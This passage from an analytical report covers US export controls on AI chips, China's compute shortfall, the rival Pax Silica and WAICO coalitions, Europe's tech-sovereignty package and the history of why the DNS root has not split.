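Brookings also compares the refusal to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities kept both out of domestic payments, although they had better networks than the local company, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up. The comparison shows that Beijing will accept worse service for many years to build a local supplier. But UnionPay didn't need machines that only one foreign company could make, and Chinese merchants weren't competing to have the world's best card network.

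Brookings is less convincing when it argues that Chinese AI companies do not need American chips and that the computing power they rent abroad is marginal. By ChinaTalk's estimate, rented chips are the largest single source of Chinese compute. Brookings also put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at "exactly zero" in June, but soon afterwards IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped there in six months. Zero may be correct for the top-end chips Nvidia can legally sell, but not for the market as a whole.

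The H200 episode shows that Washington cannot undo the split alone, because Beijing now has its own reasons to keep Nvidia out. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer it trusted. The H200 offer excluded the Blackwell chips that Chinese labs wanted most, and it came from a government that had just reversed itself twice on the H20. By July, senators were trying to write a ban into law. China might have responded differently to a lasting offer, though no American administration can easily make one.

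Beijing also steered Nvidia hardware to overseas operations rather than boycotting it entirely. This reserved the home market for Huawei and its domestic rivals while letting Chinese labs keep training on the best chips abroad. The policy suited China well, but it depended on Washington leaving overseas data centres open to Chinese labs.

### The November delays

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of that route, and Chinese companies complained within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that it could disrupt some of its overseas data centre plans. ABC News also cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas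 data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case its successor would arrive in mid-2027 or later instead of around January 2027.

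Another lab, Z.ai, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had barely taken effect when Z.ai missed the November date, so it can't have caused that part of the delay. One source partly blamed American developers' improved safeguards against distillation.

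These accounts come from unnamed people, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access. The rule allows small volumes without a licence, and officials will review applications for more. Even so, the accounts are consistent with what Tencent publicly told its investors. If Chinese chips were an adequate substitute for training, Moonshot would have no reason to expect its releases to take twice as long without rented Nvidia chips.

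Another way to cope with limited compute is to design more efficient models. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Such designs reduce the compute a lab needs for a given result, but most Chinese labs publish theirs, and American labs can adopt them too.

### Binding now, weakening later

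People who think the controls work have the stronger evidence for the present. Huawei's chips are weak and scarce largely because SMIC lacks EUV machines and Huawei lacks memory, and the controls restrict both. But Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, Chinese labs would have had much less compute than their American rivals. The companies that lost access to rented chips in November, though, had the money to pay for them.

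The change in who sells chips in China and the orders now going to SMIC and CXMT support the view that the controls speed up substitution. Industry observers quoted in the Global Times call the shift irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The Global Times is a state outlet with reason to discourage American controls, but the H200 episode supports at least the claim that relaxing the rules won't reverse the shift. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the curbs reduce access to chips in the short term but also add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

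Epoch AI projects that Huawei's AI chip output could grow faster than Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028 and still fall further behind in absolute terms. In 2026 Huawei can make about 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, equivalent to some 120,000 H100s. By 2028 that could grow eightfold, to nearly a million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output would grow only about fourfold, from 23 million to nearly 100 million, but its lead would widen by more than 70 million. A Chinese lab trying to train a frontier model would therefore be further behind than ever, although a Chinese ministry that wanted enough domestic compute to run ordinary services would be much closer to having it.

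The controls probably constrain China most between now and 2028, because the HBM stockpile is used up, rented chips are harder to get and CXMT's new capacity is not yet ready. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, Huawei's main handicap will be the weakness of each chip, because SMIC lacks better lithography machines. Denying China memory would then achieve much less than it does today, and Washington's remaining leverage would depend mostly on ASML.

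## Are other countries building their own stacks or choosing sides?

No other government is trying to replace as many layers of the stack as China. The cheaper options are to join a bloc led by the United States or China, to buy from both, or to build some layers at home and import the rest. Many governments combine these. In June 2026 the European Union proposed laws to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and three weeks later it joined an American-led coalition. Kazakhstan has joined both the American coalition and its Chinese rival.

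### Two coalitions

The American coalition is called Pax Silica. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten more that joined at a Washington summit in June, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan.

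The declaration is not binding. Its text, in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, covers every layer from minerals to frontier models. Signatories want to coordinate how they enforce rules that protect sensitive technology, and to keep "entities of concern" from controlling their networks and data centres. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", which gives no member a right to chips.

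Pax Silica has produced little so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the coalition, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress has approved or the department has spent. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, mainly a training programme with Stanford University and a planned pilot in Panama to track shipments and speed them through customs. Bean adds that the tracking could help enforce export controls on chips.

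On 15 November in San Francisco, ten members signed a further declaration that proposes five working groups. No EU country signed it, and neither did Kazakhstan. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", which may fully explain why they didn't sign.

China's coalition is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as well as Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with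 Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation, but its known obligations are just as loose. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) draws on the Kazakh government's summary of the agreement, which covers civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps, and common approaches to standards and safety. The summary contains no commitments on computing access, data sharing, procurement or controlled technology.

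Membership of WAICO or Pax Silica is a poor guide to whose stack a country uses. A WAICO member can use Nvidia chips in its data centres if the US government licenses the exports, and a Pax Silica member can run Chinese open-weight models.

### The letter of August 2026

In January Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said he wasn't interested in a "purity test" for members with ties to China. But by August his department was drafting such a test in a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser text from the June summit about light regulation and trusted supply chains. Reuters obtained the draft, in which officials wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to its report in Taipei Times. They didn't name China, but wrote that countries could not combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative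 initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether officials might still change it, according to TechCentral. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that the department had not sent the letter, and there has been no sign since then that it has.

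The countries most affected didn't rush to choose sides. Kazakhstan, the only known member of both coalitions, made no public comment. Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to develop an AI platform for research four days after the Reuters report. Uzbekistan has signed up to WAICO but also wants American technology. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said American companies had the cutting-edge chips and models while China had much cheaper open models, and "we would like to have access to both" (Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026)).

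Kazakhstan can wait because Washington needs it too. It supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors in 2025, and it has minerals that Pax Silica's members want to stop buying from China. Helberg said in January that minerals were less sensitive than chipmaking. The threat of exclusion would put more pressure on a country that mainly wants to buy accelerators.

The United States had also weakened its own case. When the 35 governments signed the statement on "trusted partnership" on 25 June, the US order still barred foreigners, including citizens of the other 34 signatories, from Anthropic's newest models.

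### The American package and the Gulf

The US government presents buying American AI as a way for countries to become independent. At a February summit in India, its delegation promoted American AI exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It aims to sell whole packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Atlantic Council describes new financing through bodies such as the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help foreign governments use AI in public services.

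Helberg told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to invest in duplicate systems, according to Brussels Report. In Clayton and colleagues' model, such duplication is also wasteful, but it results from fear of the dominant supplier. Buying chips, cloud and models as a package from one country increases that fear, because it lets a single government interrupt all three.

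The Gulf states have accepted that risk. They have capital and energy but buy their accelerators from American companies, under American export conditions. Since November, those conditions have also covered large-scale renting to Chinese companies. The UAE sent its leading AI companies, including G42 and MGX, to the June summit, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the country a "trusted global partner" in *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. Bahrain signed the June statement although it was not yet a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

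A Gulf company may own the building, the power supply and the machines, but it depends on Washington for the next generation of chips, so it doesn't have a parallel stack. Countries that side with the United States don't do so completely, either. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports American concern that the UAE is increasingly working with China on AI. It also expects the American package to face competition from home-grown technology in countries such as India, which has joined Pax Silica while pursuing its own sovereign AI.

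### Hedging in South-East Asia

South-East Asian governments are split between the two coalitions. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement. In September, Singapore's digital development ministry told parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other work with China (MDDI, 2026). ASEAN, the regional association, had no position on either coalition. The minister thought it "less meaningful" to compare initiatives one by one than to look at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner. Two months later, Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration.

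Malaysia has stayed out of Pax Silica. Its former trade minister said its policy of neutrality includes securing chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*. Wong and colleagues advise the region to keep hedging. They count Indonesia among the countries that have avoided taking sides, although it is a founding member of WAICO, a Chinese organisation. Indonesia is still due to host 170,000 Nvidia accelerators on the island of Batam from early 2027, at a campus run by an Australian company.

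The November rule on rented chips makes this kind of hedging much harder because it applies to data centres, not governments. Its limit on unlicensed compute for Chinese companies, about 760 H200s' worth, is less than 0.5% of the accelerators at a campus the size of Batam's. An operator in Malaysia or Singapore with a large Chinese tenant must therefore get a licence, find other customers or risk its future supply of Nvidia chips, even if its government remains neutral.

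Chinese customers are a big part of this business, renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad by ChinaTalk's estimate. James Chai, a researcher at a Singapore institute, said the rule cuts off a huge portion of Chinese companies' access to compute (Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*). Malaysia's neutrality policy would allow an operator there to keep its Chinese tenants by switching to Huawei's chips, but Huawei is struggling to meet demand at home and is too short of memory to supply many data centres abroad. That may change as Chinese memory production grows, and by then some operators will already have Chinese tenants to use the chips.

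The rule also shows that coalition membership gives countries little protection from export controls. Its licence requirement for chip shipments to South-East Asia covers Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and took effect four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration. Because the rule exempts companies with American parents, American cloud companies may be able to expand in the region more easily than local ones. That would leave South-East Asia more dependent on the American stack and give its governments more reason to look for an alternative.

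### What Europe would replace

Europe is building more of the stack at home than the Gulf or South-East Asia, but mostly in the upper layers. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package that includes the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. Both acts need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

The European Commission justifies its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) in the explanatory memorandum. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies control more than 70% of the market. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of 17% to 25% a year.

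The European Commission's plan would also require member states to assess which public services need protection from foreign control, and match each to one of four "sovereignty" levels for cloud services. The criteria include the infrastructure's location and who controls the software supply chain, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Companies from partner countries could still sell to the public sector if they met the required level, but for the most sensitive work the plan favours providers under European ownership and control. CCIA, an industry group backed by the big cloud companies, calls the plan discriminatory and unworkable (Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*).

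The large sums in Europe's plans are mostly targets for investment that the Commission hopes to attract, much of it from private investors. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend roughly 20 times that amount this year.

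The plans would affect some layers far more than others.

| Layer | What the plans would change | What Europe would still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | More sensitive public work for European-controlled providers | Much of the service that private companies use |
| Data centres | Triple the capacity | Accelerators, mostly from Nvidia |
| Chips | Support for advanced design and manufacturing, with faster permits | TSMC's best processes and high-bandwidth memory |
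| Models | Research on frontier and industrial AI, and support for open-source software | The strongest models, at least for now |

No European company is among the leading designers of AI accelerators. The second Chips Act would support chip design and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). But a new accelerator would also need mature software and a foundry able to make it. Gigafactories that open in the next few years will almost certainly run on American-designed chips.

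Replacing only the cloud layer is still useful, because a cut-off there takes effect at once. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a European ministry, the ministry could lose its systems the same day. If Washington blocked sales of Nvidia chips to Europe, the chips already in European data centres would keep working, and the damage would build over years as they became outdated. A European cloud running on American chips therefore protects against the sudden loss but not the gradual one. Under the three tests of fragmentation, it hardly changes the hardware suppliers, but it changes which government can give orders to the company running the service.

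### ASML as a bargaining chip

Europe controls one layer of the AI stack that America cannot replace. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators with ASML's lithography machines, so a European government could, in principle, respond to an American cut-off by withholding the machines or their servicing.

This threat would be hard to carry out. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the countries that would want to use the leverage are spread across the EU. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power. Withholding the machines would also reduce the supply of accelerators for Europe's own gigafactories. So far it is Washington that has applied pressure, persuading the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, and Congress is now considering American control over the company's servicing there. ASML probably gives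 Europe some protection against a complete cut-off, which would be ruinous for both sides, but it is much less useful in a dispute over access to one new model.

The Commission sees no conflict between its sovereignty plans and Pax Silica, which it joined on 25 June. It says international cooperation "will contribute to the EU's tech sovereignty" (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). That is reasonable for minerals and chips, because Europe can't produce enough of either soon and needs partners that are less likely than China to withhold them. It's less convincing for cloud services, because there Europe worries about depending on the United States, which leads the coalition. The Pax Silica declaration calls for "reducing coercive dependencies", by which Washington means dependence on China, but the phrase fits Europe's complaint about American cloud companies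 equally well.

### Fear of a cut-off and other motives

Governments want "AI sovereignty" for several reasons, and each requires something different. A foreign-owned data centre or chip-packaging plant can create local jobs. Keeping data at home, with a provider outside the reach of foreign courts, protects privacy even if the chips are American. A country that wants a model fluent in its own language can adapt an open-weight one. Industrial policy succeeds when domestic companies win orders, even if they use foreign equipment. Governments need suppliers that no foreign government can stop only if they fear being cut off.

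The European Commission openly warns of cases where "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". When presenting the package, von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for technology that its hospitals, energy grids and other services need (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). The Commission published its plans nine days before the order on Anthropic's models, so its fear of foreign disruption predates the order. The Commission is also responding to a shortage of data centres and to foreign laws on access to data, and it wants to win back business for European companies. Tripling data-centre capacity mainly serves those other aims, while the ownership preference for sensitive services most directly addresses the risk of foreign control.

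Other governments mostly give reasons for their choices that have little to do with the risk of being cut off. When Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, its representative spoke of using AI for the "Public Good" and of working with other countries and companies (MDDI (2025)). The Kazakh government's announcement, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), mentions AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. Uzbekistan's aide talked about price and quality. Malaysia earns 44.3% of its export revenue from electrical and electronic goods, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with both sides. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

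These statements probably understate the fear. A government waiting for a US chip licence has little to gain from saying publicly that it doesn't trust the US, and commentators who don't need a licence are blunter. Wong and colleagues cite the June order as a reason for South-East Asian countries to resist American pressure to choose. Other motives would remain even if the US committed never to cut off an ally. The EU would still object to American laws on access to data, and Uzbekistan would still want the cheaper Chinese models.

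## Why has the DNS root not split?

The root of the Domain Name System (DNS) is an internet chokepoint that governments have long feared another country could use against them. The DNS turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the root is its top level. The US Commerce Department had authority over the root until 2016. Russia and China objected to that for more than a decade, and several companies and engineers set up their own roots, but almost everyone still uses the same one.

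### How a lookup works

Suppose someone types www.example.com into a browser. Their computer passes the name to a resolver, a program that their internet provider usually runs. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, describes the lookup in *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS* (2001). The resolver queries a root server to find which servers handle .com, then queries one of those to find which servers handle example.com. One of the example.com servers gives it the address of the machine called www.

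The root servers need only one short list, the root zone file. It names each domain ending, such as .com or .cn, and the servers responsible for it, but has no entries for individual domains such as example.com. Whoever edits the file can therefore remove all of .ru, but cannot single out one Russian newspaper's domain. Twelve organisations run the 13 official root servers, and all of them distribute the same file.

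A DNS resolver needs the root servers' addresses before it can look anything up, so its software comes with them. The resolver's operator can replace them with others. The official root has authority only because operators around the world keep the default addresses.

The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains why a global system of names needs a single root. People pass names to each other in links, emails and print, so a name has to mean the same thing everywhere. If two authorities define a name differently, a resolver cannot detect the conflict and accepts the first matching answer. If the two authorities agreed to divide the names between them, with one taking those with an odd number of letters and the other the rest, they would be following a single set of rules, which amounts to a single root.

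Andrew Sullivan, who later chaired the board, called the unique root "a fact of mathematics" at a 2016 session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion meeting. Governments have fought instead about who should keep the list, which the mathematics does not determine.

### One ending with two owners

In 2001 a company called New.net sold names ending in .hola, which the official root did not include. Suppose a bakery buys pan.hola from New.net. ICANN then gives .hola to a different company, which sells pan.hola to a bank. Customers whose internet provider uses New.net's root reach the bakery, while everyone else who clicks the same link reaches the bank. An order emailed to the bakery may arrive at the bank, and the sender gets no error message because the address is valid in both systems. Resolvers also store answers and pass them on without recording which root they came from, so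 an answer from New.net's root could send even people who use the official root to the wrong site.

The .hola case comes from *Competing DNS Roots* (2001) by Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar then at Syracuse University. Mueller sorts rival roots by how their lists differ from the official one.

| The rival's list | Users of the rival root | Users of the official root |
|---|---|---|
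| Same endings, same owners | Reach everything | Reach everything |
| Official endings plus extra ones | Reach everything | Cannot reach the extra endings |
| Same ending, different owner | Reach the rival's version | Reach the official version |

Mueller accused ICANN's defenders of failing to distinguish the last two cases, since extra endings alone send nobody to the wrong place. That's fair, but extra endings can lead to a conflict later. If ICANN had wanted to create its own .hola, it would have had to either drop the idea, letting a rival influence the official list, or go ahead and put New.net's customers in the same position as the bakery in the example.

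### Rivals that few people used

In the late 1990s the DNS had only a handful of general domain endings, and one company, Network Solutions, sold all the names in .com, .net and .org. AlterNIC, an early alternate root, offered a few dozen more endings at half the price. APNIC Labs' *DNS Evolution* reports that its main operator, Eugene Kashpureff, was convicted on charges related to wire fraud. New.net followed with a similar business.

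Mueller blamed ICANN for creating the demand for rival roots. The root could have held thousands more endings, but ICANN had approved only seven and put their operators through slow, expensive negotiations. Even so, the rivals struggled to grow, because nobody wants a name that few people can reach, and internet providers have little reason to switch roots for names that hardly anyone has. Mueller thought a company like Microsoft could break this deadlock by changing the default settings on millions of computers, and so could the government of a large country whose people communicate mostly with each other. Otherwise, a rival could succeed only if ICANN was "doing something seriously wrong", so Mueller saw no harm in letting rivals try.

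By 2006, commercial alternative roots had made little headway. In *Alternative TLD Name Systems and Roots* (2006), ICANN's security advisory committee (SSAC) found little evidence that they would win a significant share. It estimated that 972 million people could not reach a name sold outside the official root. Some sellers tried to solve this with browser add-ons, but many anti-spyware programs blocked or removed them.

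ICANN later added many more domain endings, and the controversy over rivals faded. That fits Mueller's explanation, although the observation comes from Mueller's own research group, the Internet Governance Project. Some rivals still exist, including blockchain systems that have registered millions of names, but people can reach those names only if they change how their device looks them up.

Other engineers built roots that kept the official list of endings and added none. ORSN, a European network of such servers, offered independence from American operators. Paul Vixie, a leading developer of the software that most name servers used, took part. In an article on CircleID, he called people selling extra endings "generally pirates or con-men", and he feared that the first successful one would set off a rush of imitators.

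Vixie then helped to start Yeti, an experimental root, with a Japanese research project and the Beijing Internet Institute. The official list carries a digital signature that lets resolvers check that nobody has altered it. Yeti removed this signature and signed the list with its own key. Vixie had expected the signatures to make a separate root impossible, but acknowledged that Yeti had shown otherwise and offered "a precise blueprint" for building one. Vixie also said that any country that asked would hear that such independence would be "nasty, brutish, and short".

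### Governments against the American root

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) saw governments as a more serious risk to the single root than companies, because a government can order its internet providers to use a particular root. Many governments wanted domain endings in their own scripts, which ICANN did not yet offer, and some objected to US authority over the root. ICANN's power came from contracts with the US Commerce Department. According to the legal scholar Froomkin, these contracts gave ICANN most of the US government's power over the DNS.

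Other governments challenged this arrangement at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005, but the United States refused to concede. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist writes in CircleID's *The Credible Threat* that at one point it raised the prospect of reducing other countries' authority over their own country-code domains. Geist thinks the United States prevailed because nobody could credibly threaten to leave.

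In February 2006 China announced Chinese-character endings meaning "China", "company" and "network", and Geist thought China could split the root. The *People's Daily* reported that Chinese users would no longer have to go through ICANN's servers, but Tech Monitor reported substantial doubt that China had set up its own root. A translation in CircleID's *China's new domain names lost in translation* showed that China was not creating a rival .com or .net. The new endings took nothing away from the official list, and their main drawback was that most people outside China couldn't use them.

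ICANN began adding country endings in non-Latin scripts to the official root in 2010. They include .中国 ("China"), which CNNIC, the Chinese registry, runs alongside .cn. China had been building Chinese-script endings outside the official root. It now gets them from the official root, with the advantage that the names work everywhere.

### The end of the American contract

The US government let its contract with ICANN lapse in 2016. According to Mueller, Washington had intended since the 1990s to privatize control of the DNS. The Register's *Russia threatens to set up its 'own internet'* argues that ending the contract deprived Russia and China of their best argument for persuading other governments to put the DNS under the UN. Some members of Congress had opposed ending the contract, and in 2018 Mueller was still arguing against reversing the decision.

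ICANN remains a Californian corporation, so American courts can still give it orders. Victims of terrorism who had won damages from Iran but could not collect them had already asked a US court to give them Iran's domain ending, .ir. An appeals court refused, partly because a forced transfer could harm the stability of the DNS, and it drew on a brief from the US government. Farzaneh Badiei, a researcher who described the case at the Internet Governance Forum's *Domain Name System fragmentation* (2016), thought the fear behind the ruling was that Iran might turn to another root.

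Russia has nonetheless prepared to be cut off from the root. In 2014 it held an exercise that included the deletion of .ru and its Cyrillic equivalent, .рф, from the root. According to Oleg Demidov of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, the organisers rated this the least likely of their scenarios but among the most damaging. The government responded by planning a local copy of the data on Russian names. In 2019 it passed a "Sovereign Internet" law that created a National DNS, citing the risk of losing access to the root. The Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* reported in 2023 that this system replicates the global one. Russia therefore has much of the infrastructure for a separate root, but uses it to serve the same names as the global DNS.

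### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su (the old Soviet ending), help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). Russia had been preparing for such a move. Fedorov wanted to stop Russian propaganda and steer users towards reliable sources elsewhere.

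ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off within days of receiving it. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, said it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's top-level domain on its own initiative. He warned that acting on one country's request about another would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. ICANN also did not control the certificates, which other organisations issue.

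Deleting .ru would probably have done little to stop propaganda inside Russia, because the country's National DNS could have kept .ru names working there. It would have cut people outside Russia off from every .ru site, including those of hospitals, universities and critics of the war. It would also have shown every government on bad terms with the West that a backup root was worth paying for.

### A $500 bet on a Chinese root

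In *2019: The Beginning of the End of the Open Internet Era*, Robert Knake predicted that China would move to set up a separate root within a decade, with support from Russia and other authoritarian governments. Knake had been director for cybersecurity policy on Barack Obama's National Security Council and was involved in the decision to end the American contract.

Knake expects a split to happen in two steps. China would first run a faithful copy of the official list, possibly for years, and call it a stability measure. Then, during a future crisis, it would delete .tw and "drop Taiwan off the internet for half the world's population". It would then threaten to do the same to other countries and companies unless they censored themselves. Knake reasons that an open internet threatens the Chinese state, so concessions such as placing more root server copies in China had done little to change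 its plans.

Mueller offered to bet $500 against this in a 2020 article for the Internet Governance Project. Knake would win only if all of the following happened before 1 January 2030:

- China's root zone file differs from the official one.
- China requires its domestic name servers to use its own root exclusively.
- China openly invites network operators in other countries to adopt it.
- Russia supports it, with or without other authoritarian governments.

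The deadline is the fifth condition on Mueller's list.

Mueller argues that China would lose a lot by leaving the shared root, since millions of its dealings with other countries rely on names that work everywhere, and would gain little because it already blocks the sites it dislikes. Mueller also doubts that Russia, which wants autonomy, would trade dependence on an American-based body for dependence on China. Mueller accuses Washington of blaming China for fragmentation that American policy was causing, including through sanctions that were splitting the chip market.

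The terms of the bet favour Mueller. Knake's first step, a faithful Chinese copy of the root, would not count, because Mueller does not consider a root with the same contents a split. The terms also require China to publicly advertise for foreign operators, which Knake never predicted. So China could do much of what Knake describes by 2030 and Mueller would still win. Because the stakes are equal, the offer shows only that Mueller puts the chance of China meeting the terms below one half, though the article sounds far more confident.

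There is no public record that Knake accepted. The two debated the question in September 2020, according to an Internet Governance Project announcement. As of December 2026, with about three years left, there is no sign that China has met even the first condition. The official system has barely changed. *Bitflipping root-servers.net* (2026) notes that the root servers' names have not changed since 1997. But the political argument continues. Before a UN meeting in December 2025, ICANN again warned that giving its role to governments could produce a "splinternet", Space Daily reported.

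### Why nobody has left

The usual explanation is loss of reach, which accounts well for the failure of the commercial roots but explains less about China. A root that only adds endings still lets its users reach the whole official internet, so a country that adopted one would lose nothing it already had. In 2001 Mueller named China as a country that might be able to sustain its own root. Deleting or reassigning official endings would do real damage to trade, but that would deter China only if it wanted to do so.

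A government that wants to censor one newspaper can block its name or address at the network level. Removing a .com newspaper through the root would mean deleting all of .com, which would also cut off much of the world's commerce. Knake is probably right that the Chinese state sees an open internet as a threat, but it has dealt with that threat without needing a new root. Knake's example, deleting .tw, is an exception because it would be a political gesture against a whole territory.

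Copies of the root servers also lowered the tension. A technique called anycast lets many machines around the world share a root server's address, and the network sends each request to one nearby. A country can therefore host a copy without controlling one of the 13 root servers. Copies help with outages and national pride, but they don't protect anyone from a hostile edit, since they would copy the edit too. *Measuring the practical effect of DNS root server instances* (Fenglu Zhang, 2022) reported that several major Chinese networks were not using the copies inside the country. China reportedly still wants control of a root server, and *Chinese Critical Infrastructure Event* (Baker, 2020) points out that if one government got one, presumably every other government would want one too.

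ICANN's concessions probably did more to keep the root whole. Its security advisory committee (SSAC) warned in 2006 that countries wanting domain names in their own scripts might not wait for ICANN, and ICANN later allowed those names. The US government's contract with ICANN ended in 2016, which removed another grievance. These concessions left China with fewer practical reasons to split the root and fewer potential allies, even if Knake is right that such efforts failed to change its ambitions.

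American restraint has also helped keep the root whole. As far as the public record shows, the United States has never used it to cut off a country. Some people in China believe otherwise. BestHub's *DNS Fool's Guide* repeats a claim that the United States shut down Iraq's and Libya's country domains (.iq and .ly) in the early 2000s. The evidence for this is poor, but a government that believes it has as much reason to prepare for a cutoff as one with proof.

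The United States also gave up little by not cutting countries off, because a cutoff would not have worked for long. The Register imagined a president ordering .ru out of the root and soldiers forcing American operators to comply. It concluded that most Americans might lose access to Russian sites, while the rest of the world would probably carry on with an older list. That is a little optimistic, because the signatures on an old list expire within about two weeks, as a participant in the 2016 forum pointed out. Operators would then have to stop checking signatures or agree on a new key. Yeti showed that they could do so, and the list is short and public.

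Of these explanations, the ease of copying the root seems the most underrated. A country that fears being cut off can easily keep a backup and stay on the official root until it needs the backup, as Russia does. Because other countries can replace the root so quickly, control over it was never much use as a weapon, which made it easier for the US government to give up. Clayton and colleagues' theory of coercion predicts that a dominant country can gain by limiting its own power in this way.

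No country has lost its country-code domain for political reasons, so nobody knows how many others would switch to their backups if one did.

### Fragmentation above the root

Some experts think the unity of the root matters little because the internet has already split in other ways. Chatham House cites Wendy Hall and Kieron O'Hara's argument that "at least four internets" are emerging, shaped by different governments and companies. CNTI's *Protecting an Open Internet* counts state control over information as fragmentation and says it harms journalism most. Kaveh Panjbar, an engineer who helps run one of the root servers, told the 2016 forum that "higher than DNS, we are already fragmented".

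A Chinese reader who can't open a foreign newspaper gains nothing from having the newspaper's name in the official root. If fragmentation means that people in different countries cannot read the same things, the internet fragmented years ago despite having a single root.

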